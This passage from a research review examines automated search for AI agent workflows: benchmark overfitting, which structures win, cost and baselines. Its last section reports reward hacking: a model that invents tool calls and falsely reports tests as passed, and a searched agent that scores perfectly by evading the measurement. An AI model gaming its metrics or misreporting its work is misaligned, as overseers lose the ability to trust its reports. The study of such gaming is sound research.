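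AFlow shows no such drop on MATH. Its best workflow scored 55.1 percent on the validation questions, and the paper reports 56.2 percent on the test questions, apparently for the same workflow. AFlow compared only 20 candidates, averaged five runs of each, and used 119 questions, all of which reduce overshoot. The scores in its log still vary considerably. Three times, the meta agent started from the same workflow and described its change in almost the same words, as adding a step to pick the most consistent of several solutions. The resulting workflows scored 52.8, 47.2 and 52.4 percent. The programs may have differed in detail, so this variation may not all be noise, but the description of a change was a poor guide to its effect.

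### Human selection on the same benchmarks

Researchers also select among versions of a search's components, and nobody counts their trials. A research group may try many versions of a prompt, selection rule or set of operators before it runs the experiment it publishes. The published search then starts from the version that worked.

The papers show signs that information from the benchmarks reached the systems before the first official iteration. Hu and colleagues put a list of common coding mistakes into the meta agent's prompt and report that it improved the generated code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose the 40 percent threshold for their largest test after looking at the noise in preliminary runs. Their prompt for diagnosing failures warns against endless loops, and the Polyglot version adds detailed advice on how to describe a tool's inputs. Someone presumably added these instructions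 after earlier attempts had failed, which is ordinary engineering.

The building blocks have also been selected on benchmarks, over a longer period. Wang, Wei and colleagues demonstrated self-consistency on GSM8K in 2022, and AFlow took its operators from published work before testing on GSM8K again. A pattern that had done badly on the popular benchmarks probably wouldn't have become popular enough to be included.

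Choosing the best of many methods can also inflate the winning score, even on a test set that no individual search has used. AFlow's split of HumanEval leaves 131 test questions. At 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the best of twenty equally good methods would score about 5 points above their average by chance if their errors were independent. AFlow beat self-consistency by 3.1 points on this test. The real inflation should be smaller because the methods are tested on the same questions and often use the same models, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many methods researchers tried and abandoned.

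Training data may add to the problem, because a proposer that was trained on a benchmark's problems, or on articles about how to solve them, may write designs that suit the benchmark from the first round. Every measure above would count that advantage as prior knowledge, even though it came from the benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of current models, and they chose Polyglot partly because it is less well known.

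## Which workflow structures the searches select

The winning designs from Meta Agent Search, AFlow and the DGM consist mostly of parts that researchers had already described by 2023. All three papers print the code of some of their winning designs, so readers can check what each part does. The names in Meta Agent Search are a poor guide, because the meta agent names its own designs and the names often overstate what the code does.

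### The structures by function

| Function | Examples in the published designs |
|---|---|
| Several attempts, then a vote or a judge | The ARC agent writes five programs. AFlow's best workflows produce three answers on HotpotQA and MBPP and four on MATH. The DGM's SWE-bench agent makes up to three patches. |
| Critique and revision | The ARC agent revises each program three times. The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent collects three critiques of every answer. |
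| Running code or tests | The ARC agent, AFlow's MATH and MBPP workflows, and both of the DGM's best agents |
| Specialist roles and committees | The ARC agent's experts, and the physics, chemistry and biology experts in two designs for science questions |
| Early exit | AFlow's MBPP workflow skips the final repair if the program passes its test. The DGM's Polyglot agent stops once its tests pass. MaAS can stop after any layer. |
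| Better tools for viewing and editing files | Both of the DGM's best agents |
| Memory of earlier attempts | Both of the DGM's best agents show the model how its earlier attempts at the same task turned out. |

The last two functions appear only in the DGM, which is consistent with the difference in tasks. A math question takes a few calls and involves no files, while a software repair can take dozens of steps across a large codebase.

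Specialist roles are the least convincing of the structures the searches select. In the Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, one of three examples that Hu and colleagues print, the same model answers the question under four prompts, three for subject experts and one for a generalist. Each answer then gets three critiques and a revision, and a final call makes the decision, for a total of 21 calls. The critics also mark whether each answer is correct, but the program doesn't use these marks and revises even the answers that all three critics marked correct.

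The Divide and Conquer Agent splits a question into sub-problems and assigns them to its experts in a fixed rotation. The first sub-problem always goes to the physics expert, even if it is about genetics, and no expert receives the original question.

The AFlow paper by Zhang and colleagues prints an agent that Meta Agent Search found for HotpotQA. It includes a "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" that has no knowledge base to search, so the model can only write what it learned in training. The whole workflow makes 14 model calls and scored lower than a single call.

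### The ARC agent and its reviewers

The best ARC agent combines four earlier ideas, three of them kinds of feedback. Hu and colleagues compare this to crossover in evolution, where offspring combine traits of different parents. The code gives several reasons to doubt that the feedback helped, beyond the scrambling of the comments into a list of words:

- The three experts judge efficiency, readability and simplicity. An ARC answer counts as correct if the output grid matches exactly, so an ugly program is as good as a clean one.
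- The reviewers see the puzzle, the program and the reasoning behind it, but not which examples the program failed.
- They comment only once. In the second and third revisions, the model gets the same comments about a program that it may already have changed.
- A revision replaces the previous version if it solves at least one example, even if the previous version solved all three.

The tests on the example grids are more useful, and the final call receives their results in readable form. However, that call writes a new program, which the agent applies to the test grid without first trying it on the examples. Hu and colleagues don't report running the agent without its reviewers, which would show whether the reviewers contribute anything.

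### AFlow's ensembles

AFlow's best GSM8K workflow includes an ensemble. When AFlow had no ready-made ensemble operator, it built an ensemble from four ordinary calls. The first solves the problem with standard algebra, the second with a diagram or another alternative method, and the third by estimating and then refining the estimate. The fourth compares the three solutions and selects one. AFlow's standard prompt already describes ensembles, but the meta agent chose these three approaches itself.

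Using different approaches may matter more than the ensemble itself. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where repeated calls with the same prompt return almost the same answer. The winning HotpotQA and MBPP workflows make three calls with the same prompt, so if that setting applied to them, the judge was usually choosing among nearly identical answers. Asking for three different methods can lead to different mistakes without relying on randomness.

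Another MBPP workflow has the model write three to five additional test cases, but the Test operator in the printed code never runs them. They appear only in the prompt for repairing a failed program. AFlow's best MBPP workflow doesn't generate additional tests.

### The DGM's editor and its choice among patches

Six edits separate the DGM's best SWE-bench agent from the first one. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues document them, they are:

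1. The agent rejects a patch that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again.
2. The file tool can show a range of lines.
3. The file tool replaces one passage instead of the whole file. The edit fails if the passage is missing or occurs more than once.
4. When the conversation exceeds the model's context limit, the agent summarizes all but the last two messages.
5. The agent makes up to three patches, runs the project's regression tests on each (tests that existing features still work), and has a model choose among them.
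6. Each new attempt starts with the earlier patches and their test results in the prompt. The agent keeps the patch with the best test score, and a model chooses only if there is a tie.

The third edit removes a common source of accidental changes. With the original tool, changing one line of a 1,000-line file meant writing out all 1,000 lines. If the model copied each line correctly 99.99 percent of the time, about one rewrite in ten would contain an unintended change ($1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$). The new tool also reports an error when the model reproduces the passage incorrectly, whereas the old one would have overwritten the file without warning.

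The second edit made an existing ability easier to use. The first agent could already view a range of lines with a shell command, and the description of its shell tool gave an example.

The fifth edit also used functions that were apparently already in the starting code. It connected the one that chooses among patches and the one that runs regression tests to a loop. An invalid patch uses up one of the three attempts, so the agent sometimes has fewer than three patches to compare.

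The Polyglot search produced much the same design, with partial viewing, string replacement, up to three attempts and a summary of earlier test results. Because the two searches used different benchmarks, their agreement is some evidence that these features are useful. But in both searches o1 proposed the edits and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, so the agreement may partly reflect what these models tend to suggest.

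### Why these structures win

These structures mostly turn extra computation into accuracy, and a vote is the simplest case. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. With three independent answers, the probability that at least two are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

Taking a majority vote over three independent answers instead of using one raises accuracy from 70 to 78.4 percent, and five answers raise it to 83.7 percent. The gain shrinks as the errors become more correlated. Suppose that all three answers are copies of one another with probability $c$ and are otherwise independent. The vote is then right with probability $0.784 - 0.084c$, which is 74.2 percent at $c = 0.5$ and 70 percent at $c = 1$, no better than a single answer.

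Choosing among attempts with a reliable test works much better than voting, because only one attempt has to be correct. If each of three independent attempts has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3$ percent. The difference is larger on hard tasks. For an agent that solves 20 percent of tasks, as the first DGM agent did, at least two of three attempts would succeed on only 10.4 percent of tasks, but at least one would succeed on 48.8 percent. In practice, the gain is smaller because repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail together. Regression tests are also imperfect, since a patch can pass them without fixing the bug.

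Critique and revision help only if they fix more answers than they spoil. If a share $p$ of first answers is right, and a revision fixes wrong answers with probability $f$ and spoils right ones with probability $b$, accuracy rises only if

$$(1-p)f > pb.$$

At 70 percent accuracy, revision raises the score only if the chance of fixing a wrong answer, $f$, is more than 2.3 times the chance of breaking a correct one, $b$. At the 92.7 percent that GPT-4o-mini scores on GSM8K with a single call, $f$ has to be almost 13 times $b$, so it is unsurprising that a review step lowered AFlow's score on that benchmark. In the same paper, self-refine did worse than a single call on four of six benchmarks. Revising only after a failed test is safer because it usually leaves correct answers unchanged.

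The better editing tools work differently. They reduce the chance of a mistake at each step, and may even save tokens.

Not every form of extra computation helps. On HumanEval, self-consistency cost eight times as much as a single call, while AFlow's workflow cost only 2.3 times as much and scored higher. Still, the scores that guided Meta Agent Search, AFlow and the DGM did not include cost, so they did not penalize candidates for adding calls. AFlow's prompt limits the complexity of a workflow to 10, which may be one reason its winning workflows are fairly small. Early exit appears mainly where the search takes cost into account, as in MaAS, or where a test shows that the work is done.

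### Useless parts that survive

A search can also keep parts that do nothing. GPTSwarm learned to disconnect agents that lied, but those agents lowered the score. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to agents that neither raise nor lower the score.

The study used two measures from earlier research on hallucination. The first estimates how much a call's output depends on the text it received, and the second estimates how much it depends on what the model learned in training. The first was checked by asking questions about the relatives of public figures and varying the accompanying text. It was lowest when the text was irrelevant and highest when the text contained the answer.

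They then built swarms with two nodes that answered the question, two that copied existing answers and two that wrote irrelevant ones. GPTSwarm's method and two others, based on the later systems AgentNet and AgentPrune, learned the connections from the score alone. A fourth combined the score with both measures.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B | Tokens per question | Accuracy, Llama-3-70B | Tokens per question |
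|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | 80.6% | 2,294 | 72.0% | 2,282 |
| Based on AgentNet | 80.8% | 2,744 | 72.2% | 2,984 |
| Based on AgentPrune | 80.8% | 1,879 | 71.4% | 1,980 |
| Score and both measures | 80.0% | 1,589 | 71.2% | 1,563 |

The searches guided only by the score left more weight on the links from useless nodes to the final decision. The method that also used the two measures removed most of that weight and used about 31 percent fewer tokens than GPTSwarm, with accuracy 0.6 to 0.8 points lower. Most of the irrelevant text evidently had little effect on the final call, so removing it would have done little to raise the score. Because the experimenters planted these nodes, the experiment can't show how common such nodes are in real designs. It does show that a part's presence in a winning workflow is weak evidence that the part helps, which is another reason to doubt that the ARC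 agent's reviewers help.

The same pattern appeared in a hand-built pipeline with web search and file analysis, which solved 11 of 52 GAIA questions. Removing the roughly 40 percent of the evidence that the final answer depended on least left the number at 11. Removing the rest reduced it to 8, but a difference of three questions is only weak evidence of the pattern.

Chen and colleagues also found that chance successes can reinforce a bad structure. In a biological classification task, only one order of steps passed on all the available information. But workflows with a wrong order sometimes produced the right answer by chance, and the search then sampled the correct order less often. Adding a reward for steps that reduced the model's reliance on its own knowledge helped the search recover.

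### How new the designs are

The code that Hu and colleagues print looks more like a recombination of existing building blocks, although they describe their search as inventing new ones. The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent's instruction for revising an answer matches word for word the one in the hand-written self-refine agent from the initial archive, and its instruction for critics is nearly identical. Its physics and chemistry experts come from the hand-written debate agent. The new element is the arrangement, which sends every expert's answer to the critics from the other fields.

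The searches from an empty archive don't show that the meta agent invented anything either, because GPT-4's training data already described the same patterns. The paper reports these designs' scores but not their code, so readers can't check whether the designs contain anything unfamiliar.

The DGM's tools also have a clear precedent. Five of the six commands in the Polyglot agent's editor (`view`, `create`, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`) have the same names as the commands in a text editor tool that Anthropic released in October 2024 along with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote these edits. The model probably knew that tool, so the search had to discover that a better editor was worth having but did not have to invent one.

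Zhang and colleagues also note that the MBPP workflow with additional test cases closely resembles AlphaCodium, a human-designed system. They present this as a success because the search began with an empty workflow. That is reasonable if the aim is to save labor, but the resemblance is not evidence of new ideas. The edits most likely to be new are small repairs specific to one system, such as the one in Zhou and colleagues' searches that made a navigation agent ignore noise in its elevation data.

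### Goals, resources and persistence

None of the designs printed in the three papers stores a goal of its own to pursue alongside the user's task. None tries to acquire money, computing power or access, or carries information from one task to the next. The papers don't report such structures in other candidates either. Hu and colleagues inspected the generated code by hand for harmful behavior. Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored the DGM's code changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior.

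The closest examples of resource acquisition and persistence are modest. The ARC agent makes many calls per puzzle, but it stays within a limit fixed by its code and does not acquire more. The DGM's agents remember earlier attempts only while they work on one task, and the Polyglot editor's undo history disappears when the program ends. Hyperagents went further by writing themselves a memory that lasts across generations of a search. That memory serves the assigned task, but it is real persistence that nobody programmed in.

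The experiments gave the other structures little chance to improve scores. Each benchmark question was scored separately, so remembering the previous one would rarely have helped. The DGM's agents ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, so they had few resources to acquire. The absence of these structures is therefore weak evidence about searches on long tasks where resources and memory carry over. Inspecting the code also can't rule out goals inside the frozen model, which the search doesn't change.

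## Whether searched workflows beat simpler alternatives

A searched workflow usually makes more model calls than the baselines it beats, as the winning ARC agent did. A fair test would give the same budget to a simpler method, such as one well-tuned prompt, one agent with tools, or a vote over repeated answers. If the workflow still performs better, the improvement also has to be large enough to justify the resources used in the search. Few of the original papers made both comparisons.

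Multi-agent designs can lose their advantage when single agents get the same token budget. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a preprint from the same year in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent designs on multi-step reasoning questions when all of them had the same number of reasoning tokens. The preprint also identified quirks of benchmarks and model interfaces that can inflate the apparent gains from multi-agent designs.

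### Whether the meta agent learns from its earlier designs

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, reran Meta Agent Search and varied only which earlier designs the meta agent could see. In each search GPT-4o wrote 30 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the archive started with seven hand-designed agents. They compared three versions, with three searches each:

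- In the cumulative version, which is the original method, the meta agent sees every earlier design and its score.
- In the parallel version, it sees only the seven hand-designed agents, so it makes 30 separate attempts.
- In the evolutionary version, it sees the seven best agents so far.

These are the average test scores of the agents that did best on the training questions:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
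|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Searches that ignored all earlier designs did better than searches that read them on all four benchmarks. Most of the difference comes from MGSM. On the other three, the difference is under two points, which is within the variation between searches.

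The parallel version is also the best-of-30 control that the original experiments lacked. It beat the best hand-designed agent by 6.9 points on average, using only GPT-4o's existing knowledge and a choice among 30 attempts. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version improves performance. That version clearly beat the cumulative one but did no better than the parallel one on the test questions, so there is no sign that feedback helped beyond selection alone.

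The long archive seems to have made the designs worse as well as repetitive. On MGSM, the best 15 of the 30 agents averaged 22.4 percent on the training questions in the cumulative version and 39.8 percent in the parallel one. The lower scores support the AFlow paper's claim that a meta agent loses track of a long list. Each cumulative design also cost more to write than the last, because the prompt kept growing.

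A search could still be useful if its agents had different strengths, because a system could then send each question to the agent that suits it. El and colleagues compared which training questions each agent got right and found that the agents mostly succeeded on the same ones. The evolutionary version produced more similar agents than the parallel version. The cumulative agents looked the most varied, but the similarity measure makes weak agents look different from all the others.

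Even so, for 94 to 96 percent of the training questions, at least one of the 90 agents from each version answered correctly. No single agent answered nearly as many. This means little on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA, because 90 agents guessing at random would also produce at least one correct answer to nearly every question. It means more on MGSM, where the answers are numbers and so harder to guess, and where at least one of the parallel agents was right on 95 percent of the questions. But nobody has shown how to pick the right agent for each question in advance.

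### When a search repays its cost

El and colleagues compared agents by cost per correct answer. Suppose a search costs $C$ and finds an agent with accuracy $a_s$ that costs $c_s$ per question, while the best hand-designed agent has accuracy $a_h$ and costs $c_h$. After $n$ questions, a correct answer from the searched agent has cost $(C + n c_s)/(n a_s)$, compared with $c_h/a_h$ by hand. The two are equal at

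$$n^* = \frac{C}{c_h\, a_s/a_h - c_s}.$$

If the search costs $30, both agents cost one cent per question, and accuracy rises from 60 to 72 percent, the search breaks even after 15,000 questions. If the searched agent instead costs 1.1 cents per question, the search breaks even after 30,000. At 1.2 cents, the search never breaks even because both agents cost the same per correct answer.

In the experiments, the search paid for itself only with the parallel version on DROP and MMLU, where it broke even at about 15,000 questions. On MGSM, even a large gain in accuracy wasn't enough. The parallel version raised the test score from 38.4 to 51.8, which would justify a cost per question up to 35 percent higher, but the searched agent evidently cost more than that.

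This calculation assumes that a wrong answer only wastes the money spent on it. It may be reasonable to pay more for accuracy when mistakes are expensive and the user can't tell which answers are wrong. El and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis best suits tasks where answers are easy to verify.

A search that uses fewer tokens also lowers the break-even point in proportion, and much of the usual token use seems avoidable. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that AFlow's test scores soon leveled off while its searches kept using tokens, up to about 100 million on one benchmark. Its five best workflows had very similar scores. Their alternative, SCALE, scores the first few workflows in full. After that, the meta agent predicts each score itself and adjusts the prediction using 1 to 3 percent of the validation questions. SCALE cut token use by up to 83 percent and lowered the final score by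 only 0.61 percent on average. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true scores, so choosing precisely among the later candidates can't have mattered much.

### MASS: how much comes from the prompts

Researchers at Google and the University of Cambridge separated the effects of prompts and connections more directly. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, introduced Multi-Agent System Search (MASS), which works in three stages:

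1. It optimizes the prompt of a single agent with MIPRO, then the prompts of small building blocks: a vote, a critic, a debate, a summarizer and a code runner.
2. It searches for an arrangement of these blocks.
3. It optimizes all the prompts of the best arrangement together.

In its second stage, MASS divides each block's validation score by the single agent's score and converts these ratios into probabilities of keeping each block. For three blocks with ratios of 1.03, 1.00 and 0.97, the probabilities are 54, 30 and 16 percent. MASS then draws ten arrangements of up to ten agents at random, without using the results of one to choose the next, and keeps the best. The blocks always appear in the same order.

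The averages below cover eight tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They are calculated from the individual task scores because the averages printed with the stage-by-stage results are off by up to half a point.

| Version | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, plain prompt | 63.5 | |
| One agent, optimized prompt | 68.0 | 4.5 |
| Best single block, optimized prompts | 74.2 | 6.2 |
| Best arrangement of blocks | 77.3 | 3.2 |
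| All prompts optimized again together | 78.8 | 1.5 |

Arranging the blocks added 3.2 points, about a fifth of the total gain. Zhou, Wan and colleagues conclude that prompts deserve attention first. The two steps that changed only prompts together added 6.0 points. The largest step added 6.2 points, but it mixed prompts with structure, because a block such as the code runner adds a tool as well as a prompt. On MBPP, this step raised the score from 67.0 to 80.3 percent. The evidence therefore favors prompts, but less clearly than the order of the stages suggests.

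The methods compared had roughly equal costs per question. MASS averaged 78.8 over the eight tasks, while Meta Agent Search averaged 69.7, slightly less than plain debate at 70.3. On MATH with the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, MASS's workflow scored 81.0 percent at $0.0014 per question, and debate scored 71.7 percent at $0.0012. Meta Agent Search's workflow cost $0.0016 per question and scored 72.7 percent in the cost comparison and 68.0 percent in the main results. The MASS and Meta Agent Search searches each cost between $5 and $6.

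These baselines had ordinary prompts, so a vote over copies of the optimized agent would have been a harder test. MASS selected such a vote for two tasks, with nine copies of the agent for MATH and five for DROP. On MATH, a single copy with the prompt from the first optimization scored 79.3 percent, while the final workflow scored 84.7 percent. For short programming problems, MASS selected one program with three or four rounds of testing and repair, and for questions that draw on several articles, it selected a vote combined with debate.

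GPTSwarm did poorly in the same study. It scored 76.0 percent on MATH and 85.0 on HumanEval with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 61.0 and 73.0 with Flash. Three of these scores are lower than those of a single chain-of-thought call, and the fourth is lower than that of self-consistency. MASS scored 7 to 20 points higher than GPTSwarm on all four. Zhou, Wan and colleagues conclude that optimizing the graph mainly makes a dense network cheaper to run and does little for accuracy.

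Some of MASS's gains come from repairing bad prompts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompts written for Gemini sometimes failed badly, and debate scored zero on MBPP. More than half of MASS's average gain over chain of thought came from HotpotQA, where chain of thought scored only 23.6. On MBPP, self-consistency scored slightly higher than MASS, at 69.2 percent to 68.8.

Prompts and structure appear to matter more equally with newer models. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* analyzed 28,568 workflows that GPT-5.4 designed for smaller GPT-5.4 models to run on logic and math puzzles. Workflows with more specific prompts and named slots for passing on information scored 11.8 points higher than those without. Workflows in which agents added to one shared document scored 13.5 points higher than those in which agents debated. Workflows that started with several independent solvers and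 combined their answers once scored 4.5 points lower. The workflows with and without a feature may also have differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each feature.

### One model playing every role

In most multi-agent workflows, all the agents are the same model with different prompts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether one model can play all the roles in a single conversation. The program adds the first role's instructions and gets a reply, then adds the second role's instructions after that reply, and so on. Tools and conditions work as they do in the multi-agent workflow.

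Running a workflow as a single conversation can save computation because the model can reuse stored results for text it has already processed (the key-value cache). If the workflow has three steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, separate calls process 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, or 6,000 in total. A single conversation with the cache processes only 3,000.

The study also introduces OneFlow, a variant of AFlow with two meta agents. One proposes changes that should raise accuracy, and the other revises them to lower the cost. The score that guides the search subtracts a penalty for cost, so OneFlow tends to find workflows with fewer agents and longer prompts. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini, averaged over six benchmarks, and the total cost of answering the test questions.

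| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 75.3 | not reported |
| AFlow, separate calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Running a workflow's roles in one conversation performed roughly as well as running them as separate calls, although AFlow's workflow lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA. A proof in the paper shows that the two setups should behave identically, but only if each role sees the same text in both. In one conversation, later roles also see everything the earlier roles wrote. This may help a role that reviews earlier work, but it undermines voting, because the second attempt at a question is no longer independent of the first.

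The savings from using one conversation are also uncertain. The GPT-4o mini figures are estimates that count every token once, as if rereading cost nothing. In measured response times with the open model Qwen3-8B, one conversation was about as fast as separate calls for both workflows. OneFlow's shorter workflows save money more reliably. With separate calls, they cost a third as much as AFlow's at the same average score.

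This is evidence against using several agents but not against searching, because the single model still follows a workflow found by search. That workflow beat chain of thought by about four points.

Using several different models could still help, because they may have different strengths and a small model can handle the easy steps cheaply. Different models can't share a cache, so one conversation can't fully replace a workflow that combines them. In a pilot test, AFlow designed workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixture beat the best single-model workflow only on MATH and HotpotQA, by less than half a point, and lost by 5 points on HumanEval. The study presents designing good mixtures as an open problem, and one automatic search is too little evidence to dismiss them.

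### Learned pruning against random pruning

GPTSwarm's value may be in cutting costs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim for GPTSwarm and four later methods that remove agents or connections. Every method started from the same systems, with the same models, roles and prompts. For each result, the study also removed the same amount of structure at random.

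Across five starting layouts and four benchmarks, the learned methods lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 points, compared with 0.44 for random removal. The learned methods won 12 of 25 comparisons. Only DAGP clearly beat random removal, gaining 1.3 points compared with 0.1. GPTSwarm lost 4.7 points, almost entirely because in one case it cut a vital link in a chain of agents and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 86 points. Without that case, its average loss is about half a point, which is still no better than random removal.

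Randomly removing agents does little harm when the system didn't need the extra agents. On GSM8K, a single agent scored 89.8 percent, while six agents over two rounds scored between 92.3 and 94.6 percent and used roughly 160 times as many prompt tokens. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the single agent scored 50.0 percent and no six-agent system did better. A comparison with a vote over repeated answers, using the same number of tokens, would also have been useful.

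The study used models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters and gave them standard prompts, so no method could benefit from its own prompts. It tested only methods that shrink an existing system, which excludes AFlow and Meta Agent Search.

### Replies from defenders of workflow search

The most direct defense of searched workflows is that early searches were inefficient. El and colleagues improved Meta Agent Search by shortening its context, and OneFlow reached AFlow's accuracy at a third of the running cost. Another option is to train the designer. *BayesFlow* describes Weak-for-Strong Harnessing, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a small model to design workflows for stronger ones. Several of these improvements, however, make the workflows more like the simple alternatives, with fewer agents, better prompts and plain votes.

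Other defenders blame using one workflow across a whole benchmark. *HierFlow* (2026) argues that such workflows often fail in unfamiliar domains, and favors building a separate workflow for each question. The evidence for per-question workflows is modest so far. They gained little in the comparison by Wang, Xu and colleagues, and a prepared pool like the one in *FlowBank* may capture much of that gain.

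The best reply is that short questions are the wrong test, because no workflow can add much when one agent already gets 90 percent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that pruning a system shows little if the system wasn't useful to begin with. The gains hardest to explain by extra calls are on longer tasks with tools, such as those from the Darwin Gödel Machine's file editor and the navigation agent's elevation fix. Both changes improve the code around a model, and a single agent benefits from them just as much.

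Splitting work among agents has a drawback on such tasks, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls a coordination tax. Several agents have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent keeps everything it has seen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds the case for several agents strongest when they really differ, such as in their permissions, models or sensors.

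### Whether the gains last as models improve

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) compared the two across a range of applications and found that the advantage of multi-agent systems shrinks as models improve. A main reason for dividing work among agents had been that earlier models were worse at keeping track of long contexts and using tools, which models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can now do.

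*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found the same tendency in business software. Adding a separate planner agent helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent remained competitive on every platform and cost less. The planner was most useful on hard tasks. Of the 24 tasks it improved on one platform, 13 were in the hardest category, in which several steps depend on one another. The study concludes that the planner mainly makes up for limits in the model's reasoning.

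But better models are also better at designing agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to write an agent for a given type of task. The coding agents could test their work on development questions but never saw the final test. The finished agents ran on Qwen3-8B for the first three tasks below and on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other two. Scores are percentages averaged over three attempts.

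| Task | Human-made baseline | Best automated design | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 73.3 | 78.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7 | 57.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.5 | 55.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 63.7 | 60.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 32.6 | 39.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

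Only 5 of the 39 combinations of designer and task beat the baseline, which for the first three tasks was apparently a minimal agent with a standard prompt. Results also varied widely between attempts: the three agents GPT-5.4 designed for SWE-Bench scored 16.8, 50.0 and 6.8 percent.

The successful designs were simple. For math, science and programming questions, they sampled several answers with varied prompts, took a vote and sometimes ran code. For the two longer tasks, they used one model in a loop with a few tools and a reminder to check its work before finishing. None of the best designs for the reasoning tasks used tree search or divided the work between a planner and workers.

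Claude Opus improved quickly at designing agents between versions. With the same model running the finished agents, those designed by Opus 4.7 scored 39.3 percent on Terminal-Bench and 60.9 percent on SWE-Bench, compared with 26.2 and 44.3 percent for those designed by Opus 4.6. Automated design probably has the best chance of repaying its cost when a strong model designs an agent once and a cheap model runs it many times, provided that the agent stays cheap to run.

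## Gaming of the metric and side effects on safety

A workflow games the metric when it raises the score without doing the task that the experimenters wanted to measure. The DGM paper calls this objective hacking, and the literature on reinforcement learning calls it reward hacking. Luck and overfitting also inflate scores, but there the workflow does attempt the task. A search can also cause side effects, when a workflow does the task properly but damages something that nobody scored. The twenty arithmetic questions from the earlier example could produce all four problems:

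| Problem | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A workflow no better than its parent gets 16 right instead of 13. | Running it again, ideally on new questions |
| Overfitting | A prompt teaches a shortcut that works only for the kinds of expression among the twenty. | New questions |
| Gaming | The workflow lists every number from −1,000 to 1,000, and the grader accepts any reply that contains the right one. | Reading the replies, or using a different grader |
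| Side effect | The workflow runs any Python code it finds in a question, including harmful code. | A separate safety test |

A workflow that stores the answers to the questions used in the search is gaming the metric, but testing it on new questions reveals this immediately. Gaming is harder to notice when it exploits a flaw in the grader, because a test set scored by the same grader has the same flaw. Fitting an answer to the grader isn't always gaming. AFlow's meta agent learned from its logs to ask for answers in a LaTeX box, but the number in the box still had to be correct.

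The general problem is Goodhart's law, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Search makes this problem worse because it selects whatever scores highest. Suppose that 1 percent of a meta agent's proposals game the metric, and that these always outscore the rest. One of them will then win in 26 percent of searches with 30 independent candidates, and in 55 percent of searches with 80.

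The risk of gaming grows when a search creates new candidates from its highest-scoring ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one candidate with a score inflated by gaming can be selected as a parent so often that most later candidates inherit its exploit.

### The experiment on invented tool calls

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clear case of gaming in a separate experiment with the DGM. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without using any tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. The researchers used the DGM to search for an agent that did not do this.

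The search ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for a log without invented calls. Once it had achieved that, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so it ranged from 0 to 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. The edits that produced this agent first improved the record of tool calls, then tried ways of handling invented calls, such as deleting them from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by getting around the measurement without solving the problem.

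A search that returned its highest scorer would have returned the second agent. The gaming occurred even though the experimenters had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no counts, so we don't know how much hiding them helped. One run on three tasks is enough to show that such a search can produce gaming, but not to estimate how often.

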